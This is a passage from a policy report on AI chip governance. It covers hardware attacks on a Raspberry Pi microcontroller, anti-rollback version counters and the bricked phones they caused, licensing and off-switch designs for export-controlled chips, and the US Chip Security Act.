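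| Marius Muench | Brief faults in the supply voltage | The chip ran unsigned code | Switching off an optional restart function |
| Kévin Courdesses | A custom-built laser, after grinding away part of the chip's package | Unsigned code passed the signature check | None for existing chips |
| IOActive | A focused ion beam, a laboratory tool for inspecting and editing chips | Stored bits became readable, but only in combined pairs | Storing secrets in a pattern that hides them from this method |
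| Hextree | Electromagnetic pulses from a small coil | Protected memory became readable and writable | Switching off updates over USB |

The contest was about reading a secret, which a version counter is not. An owner who wants to go back to version 5 gains nothing from learning that the counter is at 2. None of the five approaches reversed a burned bit, so the memory resisted them in that narrow sense.

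Cullen and Hextree both found ways to make the chip read wrong values from intact memory, which still threatens counters. A chip that misread its counter as 1 would accept version 5, even though the fuses still held 2. Muench and Courdesses got unsigned code running. An owner who could do that would not need a downgrade, because they could run version 6 with the location check removed. IOActive's method threatens stored secrets, such as the root of AMD's version-bound keys, if a chip keeps them in similar memory. IOActive had tested the method only on the RP2350's antifuse memory, but believes it would work on antifuse memory in general.

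Raspberry Pi had fitted the chip with detectors that halt it when they sense a voltage fault. Hextree found that even at their most sensitive setting, the detectors missed enough faults to make an attack feasible. Raspberry Pi afterwards lowered its estimates of how well the detectors work and how much a laser attack costs. Muench described his entry as a project of several months with many dead ends, so the equipment may have been a small part of the expense.

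A contestant had to succeed only once, because the secret stayed known afterwards. But a chip checks its firmware at every start, so an owner running version 5 would probably have to repeat the fault each time. On a server, this could mean leaving equipment attached to every board, where an inspector could easily see it.

The contest covered one inexpensive microcontroller, and Raspberry Pi did not say how many people tried and failed. In July 2025 the company opened a second contest, for attacks that work out the chip's encryption keys from physical traces such as its power use. Almost six months later, according to Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* (2026), nobody had won, and the company removed one of the defences to make the task easier. The first contest was won only after its original deadline had passed, so the lack of a winner in those six months is weak evidence that the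 encryption is safe.

### From microcontrollers to AI accelerators

It is unclear how far these results apply to AI chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) states that existing tamper protections had not yet been extensively tested on the high-performance chips used for AI training. Much of the research concerns smart cards and microcontrollers, whereas an AI chip draws hundreds of watts, runs at gigahertz speeds and often combines several pieces of silicon in one package.

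Some of these differences help the defender. Smaller circuits and more layers of metal make it harder to find and reach a security feature. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, adds that the most common ion-beam editing tools are too coarse for the circuits on current AI chips. However, O'Gara and colleagues point out that electron microscopes and ion beams are getting cheaper, and that the industry's methods for diagnosing faulty chips also help attackers. AMD's server processors are closer to AI chips in size and complexity than the RP2350 is, and voltage faults worked on three generations of them.

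Independent tests may be difficult to arrange. O'Gara and colleagues think researchers might need the chip makers' cooperation, and suggest starting with reprogrammable chips if they can't get it. Tests on reprogrammable chips could compare defences but would not reveal a mistake in the permanent start-up code of a particular NVIDIA product. A contest like Raspberry Pi's, run on a real accelerator before it goes on sale, would be more informative. The prize would have to be much larger, because a working attack on AI chips could be worth far more than $20,000 to a private buyer.

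### Cost per chip and cost per fleet

Dividing the formula from the consoles, *F* + *N* × *m*, by the number of chips gives the cost per chip:

*F* ÷ *N* + *m*

A larger fleet spreads the cost of finding the attack, *F*, over more chips, but the cost of applying it to each chip, *m*, stays the same. If someone can find the attack once and then distribute it as a file, *m* is close to zero. If someone has to work on every chip, the average cost per chip cannot fall below *m*.

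Suppose that either kind of attack costs $1 million to find. Applying the copyable one costs $1 per chip, and the other takes $2,000 of labour, equipment and damaged hardware. These figures are invented:

| Attack | Total for one chip | Total for 10,000 chips | Cost per chip at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyable | $1,000,001 | $1.01 million | $101 |
| Repeated on every unit | $1,002,000 | $21 million | $2,100 |

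The two attacks cost almost the same for a hobbyist with one device, but the second costs about 20 times as much as the first for the owner of a large cluster.

Leviev's tool and the old trusted applications can be copied from one device to another, at least when both run the same software. Attackers have to repeat the RP2350 attacks on each chip, although later attackers can skip the months of research.

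AMD's extracted keys could fall into either group, depending on what the verifier checks. A cloud customer who wants to know only that a server is a genuine AMD machine will accept a key from any AMD chip, so one extraction could cover a whole data centre. A regulator with a list of 10,000 chip identities would expect a report signed with a different key from each, so the owner would need to extract 10,000 keys. The regulator could also spot two machines using the same key. A register of chips makes forging reports harder without any change to the hardware.

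The $2,000 in the example is small compared with the budget of the attacker Petrie has in mind. His design is meant to protect fleets of 10,000 chips or more, mainly against a secret project with $1 billion to spend, or $100,000 per chip for a fleet of 10,000.

Petrie proposes to raise the cost by putting thousands of small security circuits on each chip, every one of which checks for a current licence before allowing some essential operation. Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. On a chip the size of NVIDIA's H100, which has 80 billion, 10,000 of them would take up about

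10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80,000,000,000 = 0.5 per cent

of the transistors. An attacker using voltage faults or an ion beam would have to defeat most of these circuits on every chip without damaging the logic beside them. Nobody could remove the checks by reinstalling old firmware, because they would be part of the circuitry. The proposal is a design on paper, though, and Petrie reports no test of it.

Repeating a circuit 10,000 times offers little protection against a mistake in its design, since the same attack would work on every copy. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several designs on one chip, some with different cryptography and some with none. O'Gara and colleagues similarly argue for variety between chips, so that an attack on one design doesn't work on the others. They also expect frequent replacement to help, since AI chips last only about three years and each new generation can fix the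 vulnerabilities found in the previous one. But with several designs, the manufacturer would have to test, sign and update several versions of its security firmware, and remember to raise the counter on each.

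## Case reports: what blocked downgrades cost legitimate users

Raising a counter also prevents owners who never meant to evade anything from reinstalling old firmware. Updates sometimes introduce faults, and the usual remedy is to go back to the last version that worked. In Android Authority's *I've been a OnePlus fan for 12 years* (2026), a long-time customer of the phone maker OnePlus lists some reasons to downgrade, such as a bug that drains the battery or a graphics driver that conflicts with other software. Once the counter has risen, an owner with such a fault has to wait for the manufacturer to fix it.

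An attempted downgrade may brick a device that installs the old firmware first and checks it only at start-up. If the device checks the firmware before installing it, it can reject the old version and keep running the new one. Most public examples of both outcomes involve phones and come from press reports and forum posts, which rarely include the number of owners affected.

### Xiaomi: one counter, two outcomes

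In July 2018, Xiaomi released a test version of its phone software, MIUI 10, for eight models. On the Redmi Note 5 Pro, the update turned on rollback protection without notice, according to XDA Developers' *Xiaomi’s Anti-Rollback Protection Explained*. Some users disliked the test version, tried to go back to the stable MIUI 9, and bricked their phones.

The outcome depended on how users tried to install the older software. Xiaomi's own installation program and the phone's bootloader compared version numbers first and rejected software that was too old, so the phone kept working. TWRP, a popular unofficial tool, overwrote the new software with the old without comparing versions, and the phone then couldn't start. XDA Developers attributes nearly all the bricked phones to TWRP.

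A special recovery mode could restore these phones, but it required an account authorised by Xiaomi. Owners had to visit an official service centre or pay to use somebody else's account.

Xiaomi said on its forum that the protection was for stability and security, and warned that downgrading would brick the phone. The statement, quoted by Gadgets 360, refers to release 8.7.6, but XDA Developers found the protection in 8.7.5, so the warning may have come one release too late. Xiaomi suggested that users unlock their phones and install other software before updating. But it made owners wait for permission to unlock, for 15 days in early 2018 and up to 60 days in some cases later that year.

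Xiaomi had introduced the waiting period and the recovery-mode restriction to stop unofficial retailers from importing Chinese phones and selling them with altered software, which sometimes included malware. XDA Developers describes the rollback protection as part of the same effort. The users it affected in July were volunteers testing Xiaomi's software.

### Google: a warning, and a second slot that didn't work

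Google gave its customers much clearer notice. In August 2022, Android 13 raised the counter on the Pixel 6, 6 Pro and 6a, and Google's installation tool warned in capital letters that users could not return to Android 12. According to 9to5Google, Google confirmed on 16 August that the earlier bootloader had a security flaw. Some owners were still annoyed. Whitwam's *Android 13 Is A One Way Trip For Pixel 6 Owners* cites Shawn Willden, who works on Android's hardware security, as saying that phone makers rarely use these counters because they are complicated to implement and can upset users.

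Android Police describes a failure that the warning didn't cover. A developer's Pixel 6 failed to start a modified version of Android 13 and switched to its second slot, as it should. That slot still held Android 12, which the raised counter blocked. There was no known way to switch back to the first slot, so the phone was effectively bricked.

The Pixel raised its counter after Android 13 had started successfully in one slot, which made the backup slot unusable until the owner updated it too. Within days, Google published instructions for installing the new bootloader in both slots, according to 9to5Google (2022). NVIDIA's DRIVE bootloader avoids disabling the backup by raising its counter only to the lower of the two slots' version numbers.

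Android Police called the odds of a consumer's phone failing this way "vanishingly small" and expected the next update to remove the risk. GrapheneOS, a project that makes a security-focused version of Android, considered the mixture of old and new firmware safe on a locked phone but changed its installer anyway. e Foundation, which maintains another version of Android, describes a safer order in a note in its code. The order is to install the new firmware in the unused slot, start the phone from it, and then do the same with the other slot. This order also reveals a backup slot that is broken for an unrelated reason.

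Google has since raised the counter on other models, in May 2025 for the Pixel 6 and Pixel 8 ranges and in May 2026 for four Pixel 10 models. Google's *Factory Images for Nexus and Pixel Devices* carries the same warning about the second slot for both updates. Almost four years after the first case, people who installed the software by hand therefore still had to prepare the backup themselves. Google's staff have signed recovery software that could rescue some of the bricked phones, but owners can't get it, according to Android Authority's *Pixel 10's May update blocks Android downgrades, recovery issues remain unresolved* (2026).

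The May 2026 update also shows how a blocked downgrade can harm users without bricking their phones. PiunikaWeb (2026), a small technology news site, reports that the update left two serious faults from March unfixed on Pixel phones, one that drained the battery and another that made phones restart endlessly. A Pixel 10 owner with the battery fault who installed the update would still have had the fault and could no longer go back to a pre-March version.

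### OnePlus: a permanent fuse and a "temporary" pause

In January 2026, XDA forum members warned that new software for several OnePlus phones burned a fuse and that installing older software afterward would brick the phone. 9to5Google's *OnePlus update starts bricking phones when you try to install older software* lists the OnePlus 13, 13T and 15 as affected. Third-party repair tools reportedly stopped working on phones with the burned fuse. Consumer Rights Wiki's *Oneplus phone update introduces hardware anti-rollback* cites user reports that a failed downgrade required a new motherboard. These are claims by users and repair services, and the number of bricked phones is unknown.

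OnePlus also removed its official downgrade packages. About nine days after the first reports, it told Android Authority that it had "temporarily paused" downgrades for security reasons and would restore them in its next routine update (*Here's why OnePlus bricked your phone when you tried downgrading it*, 2026). Until then, customers who wanted to downgrade could contact its after-sales service.

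A burned fuse is permanent. If OnePlus had raised the counter, it could restore downgrades only by reissuing the old software with a higher security version number. Alternatively, the counter may not have risen on every phone the statement covered, since the statement concerned the international software and the first reports concerned the Chinese version. *OnePlus Android 16 Anti Rollback is Here!*, on the hobbyist site DroidWin, later reported that OnePlus had begun releasing downgrade packages again, but this doesn't establish whether they worked on phones with a burned fuse.

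| Case | Notice to owners | What happened with old software | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi Redmi Note 5 Pro, 2018 | None beforehand | Official tools refused it, but an unofficial tool installed it and bricked the phone | None to the old version; service centres could repair bricked phones |
| Google Pixel 6, 2022 | A warning in the installation tool | The phone wouldn't start it, even as a backup | A reissued Android 12, for developers |
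| OnePlus 13, 13T and 15, 2026 | A statement about nine days after the first reports | Users reported bricked phones | After-sales service, then a promised update |

Of the three, only Google reissued old software in a form that clearly works on phones with a raised counter. The Xiaomi case has the simplest lesson for an AI chip, which is that every installation route, including those the manufacturer didn't create, should check the version before overwriting working firmware. Since a manufacturer can't control other people's tools, the chip itself would have to do this check or keep a protected copy of firmware that it can still start.

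### When the fault is in a data centre

Faults in AI chip firmware are harder for outsiders to study. Operators have commercial reasons not to disclose lost output, so most of the public evidence comes from NVIDIA's documents.

NVIDIA warns that with firmware 1.6.0 on HGX Hopper server boards, a GPU in Protected PCIe mode, one of the confidential computing modes, might "fall off the bus" during start-up. The server then loses its connection to the GPU and can't use it. NVIDIA tells operators using this mode to install 1.7.0 instead. It doesn't state how often the fault occurred or how long operators waited for the fix.

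An operator with such a fault would normally consider going back to the previous firmware until a fix arrives. If the faulty version had raised the counter, the operator could not go back and would have to leave the protected mode, put up with disappearing GPUs, or wait. Leaving the mode might not be possible if the operator had promised customers that nobody running the server could see their data. Secure AI users already face a similar restriction, because NVIDIA doesn't support their return from 1.8.0 to earlier firmware.

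NVIDIA documents downgrades as part of ordinary maintenance. Its firmware guide for the DGX H100, an eight-GPU server, has a chapter on forcing a firmware downgrade (NVIDIA, 2024), though some components may not accept old firmware. NVIDIA also warns in the guide that a heavy workload during an update can leave a component unusable, so installing a fix has its own risks.

The faults that NVIDIA corrects are often mundane but troublesome. The *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 25.04.3* lists missing readings from power supply sensors, missing monitoring data from the part of the server that holds the GPUs, and a fault that prevented operators from reading the GPU's firmware version through the server's management interface. NVIDIA doesn't identify which of these faults came from earlier updates. If a regulator relied on that interface, the fault in version reporting could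 make an honest operator look evasive.

A small loss of performance adds up across a large fleet. Suppose an update slows 10,000 GPUs by 2 per cent, and the manufacturer takes 21 days to fix it. These figures are invented, but the arithmetic is simple:

10,000 GPUs × 24 hours × 21 days × 2 per cent = 100,800 GPU-hours

That is the same as shutting down the whole fleet for about ten hours. NVIDIA's 25.04.3 guide lists an update time of about 15 minutes for a server's GPU components. If a downgrade took as long and the GPUs were idle only during that time, it would lose 10,000 × 0.25 = 2,500 GPU-hours, about a fortieth of the loss from waiting.

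A start-up fault could be worse. If 1 per cent of the GPUs (100) dropped off the bus, each in a different server, and the work needed all eight GPUs in a server, 800 GPUs would sit idle. Over the same 21 days, the operator would lose 403,200 GPU-hours.

When a downgrade is blocked, an operator can sometimes undo a different update. In *25.12.0 Incompatible With Latest Pixel 10 Android Update* (2026), a thread on a forum for the router software OpenWrt, one user's Pixel 10 stopped connecting to Wi-Fi after its March update. The user believed that the phone couldn't be downgraded, so they downgraded a router instead. They may have been mistaken, because Google's documented counter increase for the Pixel 10 came only in May. If new GPU firmware clashed with a driver, the operator of an AI cluster might similarly reinstall the old driver. But if the location check ran partly in the driver, the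 chip would have to refuse some old drivers too.

### Five ways to reduce the harm

The simplest remedy is to raise the counter rarely, so that an operator can go back from version 7 to version 6 at the first sign of trouble. But version 6 then stays usable even after someone finds a way around its location check. Similarly, many phones in Busch and colleagues' survey still loaded old programs with published flaws.

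A manufacturer can also delay the ratchet until a trial period ends. AMD's separate commit command allows this on its server processors. A successful start is too short a trial to reveal a battery fault or a 2 per cent loss of performance, but a longer trial gives an evasive owner more time. Suppose version 7 closes a bypass in version 6, and operators have 30 days before the counter must rise. A fleet of 10,000 chips could spend

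10,000 × 24 × 30 = 7.2 million GPU-hours

on version 6 without an effective location check. The owner gets that time whether or not version 7 has a fault. A trial of any fixed length can also end before a repair arrives, as it would have for the Pixel faults that lasted from March into May.

Testing the update on 100 chips first would protect the operator from a bad release but wouldn't shorten the window, because the other 9,900 chips would still be running version 6. A regulator could require attestation during the trial and ask for an explanation whenever a chip returned to version 6. This would work only if the version 6 bypass didn't also let the owner forge the attestation. The trial would also need a fixed end, because if it restarted with each reinstallation, an owner could keep the counter from ever rising.

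Keeping two firmware slots protects against an update that doesn't start at all, provided the device raises the counter only after both slots hold firmware that the new value allows. This delay keeps the old version usable for longer, and once both slots hold version 7, both have its fault.

A vendor can let operators return to old code without lowering the counter by reissuing that code with a higher version number. Google did this on 29 August 2022, about two weeks after Android 13 came out. Google's *Developer Support images for Pixel* offers versions of Android 12 with a repaired bootloader and a higher security version number, so a Pixel 6 or 6 Pro with a raised counter can boot them. Google made these images for app developers and warns others not to use them. The images receive no automatic security updates, and apps that require a certified version of Android might not work properly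 on them.

Google could do this because the flaw was in the bootloader, which it could replace while leaving most of Android 12 unchanged. An AI chip maker could similarly combine the older, faster parts of version 6 with the repaired location check from version 7. Reissuing version 6 unchanged would bring back the bypass. If the repaired check itself caused the slowdown, the manufacturer would have no safe older version of it to restore. The operator would also have to wait while the manufacturer built and tested the combination.

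A signed exception could let a particular chip run old firmware for a limited time. The chip's start-up code would have to support exceptions from the beginning, since the manufacturer can't clear a burned fuse. Like Apple's approvals, each exception should be tied to a specific chip and a fresh challenge. This suits a broken server or a researcher with a few chips. After a bad update to a whole fleet, however, the manufacturer might have to approve 10,000 exceptions quickly, and it would be difficult to review each request carefully.

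Xiaomi restricted its recovery mode to authorised accounts, and people with such accounts began selling access. For an AI chip, a bribed employee or a stolen signing key could lead to similar sales, so an independent party would need to record every exception to the downgrade block.

### Repair, resale and abandoned products

Blocked downgrades can keep causing trouble after the fault that prompted them is gone. If a repairer fits a spare GPU with a higher counter, it may not be able to run the older firmware used by the rest of the cluster. The operator would then have to update every GPU or run a mix of versions that the manufacturer may not have tested. A second-hand buyer has the same problem and can't reset the counter to make the chip work with older equipment. A seller could reduce the risk by disclosing the counter's value, if the chip reports it.

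Researchers also need old versions, to reproduce a reported flaw or measure the effect of an update. After the counter rises, they need a device that has never been updated, a special development unit or an exception. Independent developers have struggled even when the manufacturer cooperated. XDA Developers' *Xiaomi needs a better way to unbrick its devices* describes how developers of alternative software for Xiaomi phones learned by trial and error which actions would brick models with Qualcomm chips. They had little such experience with MediaTek models, and the risk of bricking complicated their work on the Redmi Note 8 Pro, even though Xiaomi had donated five of the phones.

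An owner who can't install older software on a phone depends more on the manufacturer for new software. In July 2026, about six months after the dispute over downgrades, OnePlus announced that it was leaving the United States and Europe. *It's official* (Jonnalagadda, 2026) reports that the company was also winding down OxygenOS, its international software. OnePlus said it planned to keep supporting existing phones, according to *Are OnePlus Phones Still Safe To Use?* (Wang, 2026). In late September, *OnePlus Flaws Let Malicious Apps Gain Root Access* (Jungco, 2026) reported two unpatched flaws in OxygenOS that could give an installed app full control of the phone.

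Downgrading wouldn't necessarily have helped these owners, since older versions might have the same flaws. But on phones with a burned fuse, alternative software built for the earlier firmware could brick the phone, so owners would have to wait for volunteers to adapt it to the newer firmware. If an AI chip maker closed or withdrew from a country, its customers might have no alternative software, because secure boot would reject any firmware the maker hadn't signed.

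### What NIST and EU law say about going back

NIST's firmware resilience guidelines, SP 800-193, recommend an update mechanism that can prevent an *unauthorised* return to an older version with a known weakness, which does not rule out authorised rollback. Recovery is one of the guidelines' three principles, alongside protection and detection, and means restoring firmware to a sound state after corruption. A new version that is slow but intact isn't corrupted, so a recovery mechanism might reinstall it. The guidelines are also voluntary. For a governance feature, the manufacturer and the regulator would still have to agree on who could authorise a rollback and how quickly an operator could expect an answer.

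The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU, most of which apply from December 2027. It allows manufacturers to keep public archives of old software if they warn users about the risks of unsupported versions. But if an update has raised a chip's version counter, the archived firmware could be unusable on that chip, and the Act doesn't give owners a general right to reinstall old firmware.

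Other provisions deal with abandoned products and bad updates. Manufacturers must handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, unless the product's expected life is shorter, and must keep each security update available for at least ten years or the rest of the support period, whichever is longer. Users must be able to postpone or opt out of automatic security updates, although the Act's introductory text exempts products meant for professional networks, an exemption that would probably cover most AI servers.

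The Act also requires manufacturers to deliver security updates separately from new functions where technically feasible. A chip maker that bundled a location check with an urgent security fix might therefore have to justify doing so in the EU. If it released them separately, an operator could install the fix without the check, unless another law required the check.

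## Policy proposals: downgrade prevention for licensed and location-verified chips

By December 2026, the US Congress was close to passing a law that would require exported AI chips to have some safeguard against smuggling, possibly a location check. Some researchers and at least one member of Congress want to go further and make chips stop working without a licence. Licensing and location checks make different demands on downgrade protection. A licensed chip has to enforce its own licence, often where no regulator can see it, so it must be unable to run firmware without the licence check. A location check only produces reports, so it may be enough for a regulator to notice when a chip stops reporting or reports old firmware.

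### Offline licensing step by step

Petrie's 2024 paper, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, describes a licensing scheme simple enough to add to existing chips through a firmware update. It builds on two January 2024 reports, one by CNAS and one by the RAND Corporation.

A licence is a small file containing one chip's identifier, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. The regulator signs the file with its private key. The matching public key is part of the chip's firmware, so an owner who replaced it would invalidate the manufacturer's signature on the firmware.

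Suppose a licence is for chip *d*, has the number *n* and allows *a* cycles, and *N* is the highest licence number the chip has already used. After secure boot, the chip accepts the licence only if the regulator's signature is valid and

*d* = the chip's own identifier, *n* > *N*, and *a* is a sensible amount

The chip then records *n* as the new *N* and adds *a* to its usage meter. The meter falls with every clock cycle, and when it reaches zero, the chip halts and checks for another licence. If there is none, it returns an error message and does not resume computing.

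The identifier prevents an owner from using one licence on thousands of chips, and the number prevents them from using it twice. The chip needs no network connection because the owner can email the regulator a list of identifiers and load the licences by hand.

Petrie chose clock cycles because they closely track the time a chip is in use and every AI chip can count them. The scheme only has to switch chips on or off, so he thinks it would probably be simpler to build than NVIDIA's mining limiter, which had to detect a particular kind of program. An owner might tamper with the meter, but chips probably have several clocks, so the firmware could compare them and cancel the remaining allowance if they don't match.

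Version 6 of the firmware adds a licence check that version 5 lacks. When the owner installs version 6, the counter rises to 2 and the chip signs a report that includes the counter's value. The regulator should treat the chip as licensed only after checking that report, because an owner who could still go back to version 5 could use the chip without a licence.

Petrie rates rollback protection as highly important and attestation of the version counter as moderately important. The second rating seems too low when a chip's owner wants to evade the rule, because without attestation a regulator has only the owner's word that the counter increased.

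### A limited supply of fuses

The chip has to store *N* where its owner can't rewrite it. If *N* were in ordinary flash memory, the owner could restore an earlier copy of the record, even a signed one, and reuse the same licence. Petrie suggests using spare fuses, and guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of them.

His sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. He gives no clock speed, but at an assumed 1.75 GHz the licence would last

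10¹⁵ ÷ (1.75 × 10⁹) ≈ 571,000 seconds ≈ 6.6 days

If each licence burns one fuse, 100 spare fuses would last

100 × 6.6 days = 660 days, or about 1.8 years

That is less than the roughly three-year life that O'Gara and colleagues give for an AI chip. After using its last fuse, the chip could record no more licences and would have to stop. Storing every fuse in triplicate, as CHIPS Alliance recommends for version counters, would leave room for only 33 licences, or about seven months.

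Restarts would use up the fuses faster because, in Petrie's design, any unused allowance disappears when the chip loses power. A chip that restarted every day would exhaust 100 fuses in 100 days. Saving the unused allowance would require memory that the firmware can rewrite but the owner can't.

Longer licences would make the fuses last. To cover three years without restarts, at the same clock speed, each licence would need to be this long:

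| Spare fuses | Length of each licence | Clock cycles per licence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110 days | 1.7 × 10¹⁶ |
| 100 | 11 days | 1.7 × 10¹⁵ |
| 500 | 2.2 days | 3.3 × 10¹⁴ |

However, a smuggled chip also keeps working until its last licence runs out, and 110 days might be enough for a large training run. An owner could stockpile licences to extend this time, with five unused 11-day licences adding 55 days. Petrie therefore suggests that regulators issue new licences only to chips whose attestation reports show that they have used the old ones.

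He also describes a version that needs no permanent record of licences, and so uses no fuses. Each time the chip starts, it generates a request containing a random number, and the owner sends this to the regulator. The chip accepts only a signed reply to that request. After a power cut, a data centre with 10,000 chips would have to send 10,000 requests, and each chip would wait for its reply. The regulator could automate replies to approved owners, but a fault in its service could keep a whole data centre from restarting.

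### Chips already sold

An owner whose chip runs version 5 can simply decline version 6, and each proposed remedy reaches only some of these owners.

Setting the counter to 2 in the factory works for new chips, because they never accept version 5. Older chips stay unrestricted until they wear out or their owners replace them. If a company with 30,000 of them replaced 10,000 a year, it would still have 10,000 after two years. Unrestricted chips might also sell for more second-hand, which would give buyers a reason to keep using them longer.

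Making future purchases depend on the update would influence a company that buys chips every year. Petrie suggests that owners who refuse should lose their "presumption of approval", under which the US Commerce Department starts by assuming it will approve an export. To apply this properly, the department would need to know how many chips each company has. Otherwise, a company with 10,000 chips could update 6,000, report only those, and leave the other 4,000 on version 5. Each company should therefore have to provide a report or a credible explanation for every chip it bought, according to the seller's records.

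Smugglers may not care about future approval. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy describes how shell companies or distributors import chips legally into a third country, relabel them and send them to China. The shell companies then disappear, and a new one can place the next order.

Losing a warranty is a weaker penalty. With invented figures of $30,000 per chip and a 3 per cent annual failure rate, the warranty would be worth about $900 per chip per year. A company with a strong reason to avoid licensing might well accept that cost, and a smuggled chip may have no usable warranty to lose.

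Expiring licences can't secure the first installation, because a chip on version 5 doesn't need a licence. They are more useful afterwards. Suppose someone finds a way around version 6's location check, and version 7, which has security version number 3, fixes the flaw. The regulator can then refuse new licences to any chip whose report shows a counter below 3. With 11-day licences, an owner who stayed on version 6 could keep using the chip for 11 days, plus the length of any stockpiled licences. The method fails if the flaw in version 6 also lets the owner disable the licence check or forge the chip's reports.

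A government could also offer owners something in return for accepting restrictions. Petrie suggests that chip makers might add licensing if it let them sell to customers whom export controls would otherwise exclude. O'Gara and colleagues similarly argue that location checks might spare some countries from new export controls, but they expect governments to want several layers of protection anyway. Such an offer works best for new chips, when the buyer still needs permission, because owners who already have unrestricted chips have less to gain from accepting restrictions.

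### Moving the check into hardware

With CNAS's proposed security module, an owner who declined updates would lose the use of the chip, whereas declining Petrie's firmware carries no penalty by itself. But the module's own code would need downgrade protection, and manufacturers could not add the full design to existing chips through a firmware update because those chips lack some of the required parts.

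O'Gara and colleagues are more cautious about licensing, which they present as an option if the risks from AI come to justify it, or for less trusted users. Their report, based on an August 2024 workshop, covers version counters, secure meters, clocks and tamper protection as separate components. They want the whole system to resist well-resourced attackers, possibly including states. They also argue for starting research early, because chip design changes take a long time to reach production. Petrie expected the firmware scheme to be possible within a year and a stronger hardware version to take two to four years.

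Petrie's 2025 embedded off-switch puts the licence check in the chip's circuits, so the check needs no version counter. But the manufacturer can't correct a mistake in those circuits after making the chip.

| Design | What a downgrade could remove | Could it reach chips already sold? |
|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing in firmware | The licence check, unless the counter has risen | Yes, if the owner installs it |
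| CNAS's security module | Nothing, if the module is sound and knows the current version | No, because they lack some of the parts |
| Embedded off-switch | Other governance features in the firmware, but not the licence check | No |

An off-switch could also help protect features that remain in firmware. The regulator could issue licences only to chips whose reports show version 6 or later. A chip that returned to version 5 could then hide its location only until its current licence ran out. Enforcing the minimum version this way would use no fuses, and the regulator could lower the minimum again if version 6 proved faulty. This approach would depend on old firmware being unable to forge a report for a newer version, which AMD's version-bound keys are meant to ensure.

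These designs come from a small group of researchers. Gabriel Kulp led the RAND report on which Petrie built, and Kulp and Petrie both contributed to the ten-author report by O'Gara and colleagues. Their agreement that licensing is technically possible is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among separate teams would be. Nobody has publicly demonstrated any of the three designs on a commercial AI chip.

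### The Chip Security Act

Sponsors introduced the Chip Security Act, a US bill against chip smuggling, in both houses of Congress in May 2025. The original Senate text defines a "chip security mechanism" as a software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanism (U.S. Congress). A narrower House amendment that August would have required every covered chip to have, before export, a mechanism that "permits location verification" (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025).

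The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the bill in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. In June, Republican Representative Bill Huizenga, one of the sponsors, offered a longer text. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would give the Commerce Department a year to require a mechanism on exported AI chips that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted them to a country of concern. It lists several acceptable kinds:

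- regular audits or inventories at the approved site
- regular statements from a trusted company, usually with its headquarters in the US, that it can account for all its chips
- "ping-based" location checks, using a trusted server and secure software or firmware
- other methods that Commerce considers reliable enough

The amendment calls the company statements "attestations", but they don't involve remote attestation. Of the three specific methods, only the ping requires anything from the chip.

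In a ping-based check, a server at a known place sends a message to the chip, and the chip returns a reply signed with its own key. The server measures the delay, *t*. Since no signal travels faster than light, *c*, the chip's distance can be at most

*c* × *t* ÷ 2

A reply that takes 10 milliseconds must come from within 1,500 km. An owner can make the chip look further away by delaying the reply, but can't make it look closer. According to Transformer, researchers have demonstrated the method with NVIDIA's H100.

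An owner could cheat location verification by copying the chip's private key to another computer. A small machine in Malaysia might then respond to location checks in place of a chip in China. Old firmware could expose the key, as it did on AMD's early server processors. Tying keys to the firmware version would help prevent this.

Huizenga's amendment contains nothing about firmware versions, downgrades or version counters. It may not be read as directing Commerce to require location checks that involve physical changes to hardware, or mechanisms that hinder a chip's function, such as a kill switch. These clauses don't ban such designs outright or limit Commerce's other legal powers, but in practice they steer the department away from stronger designs and towards location checks in software and firmware, which an owner might undo by installing an older version. A chip that went back to version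 5 would also keep computing, so the regulator would have to detect the downgrade some other way.

Under the amendment, Commerce's final rule "may include" a requirement that exporters or other companies report chips that fail a check, covering cases with evidence that somebody tried to disable, fool or circumvent the mechanism. A chip without the location check would presumably stop answering pings, which would count as a failure to confirm its location. Commerce could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and user, which it would need to notice when a chip stops answering.

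Later annual studies would look at ways to prevent tampering and estimate the cost of defeating them "at-scale". Commerce could then require better mechanisms, possibly including downgrade protection. It might instead require downgrade protection in the first rule if it judged the existing protection on chips good enough.

The amendment would have less effect on chips already abroad, because its main requirement applies when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. The requirement would not apply to a chip that stays with its foreign owner, though Commerce could still verify the chip's location. Chips in the United States are exempt.

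The bill has since moved closer to becoming law as part of the annual defence bill. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) said it would go into the Senate's version, and by November it had, according to *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026). In early December, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) cited unnamed people who said congressional leaders had approved it for the final package with minimal changes.

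Congress had not published or voted on the final text, so it was unclear whether the law would mention firmware versions. Eastland describes the requirement as a mechanism for tracking location or monitoring inventory. If monitoring inventory is enough, a company could comply without new firmware.

### Fleet Intelligence and a possible licensing law

Without waiting for the law, NVIDIA announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require some AI-focused cloud companies outside the US to use its Fleet Intelligence software. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the software verifies which chips a company has and where they are, for audits by the Commerce Department. NVIDIA says the software covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, and that NVIDIA staff will also check customers' sites after delivery.

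NVIDIA had introduced the tool a year earlier to help customers monitor their chips' performance. Its new use resembles Petrie's idea of tying compliance to future purchases, since a cloud company that refuses may find it harder to buy more chips. The arrangement puts less pressure on a company that has stopped buying from NVIDIA. Neither CBS News nor Eastland mentions a minimum firmware version.

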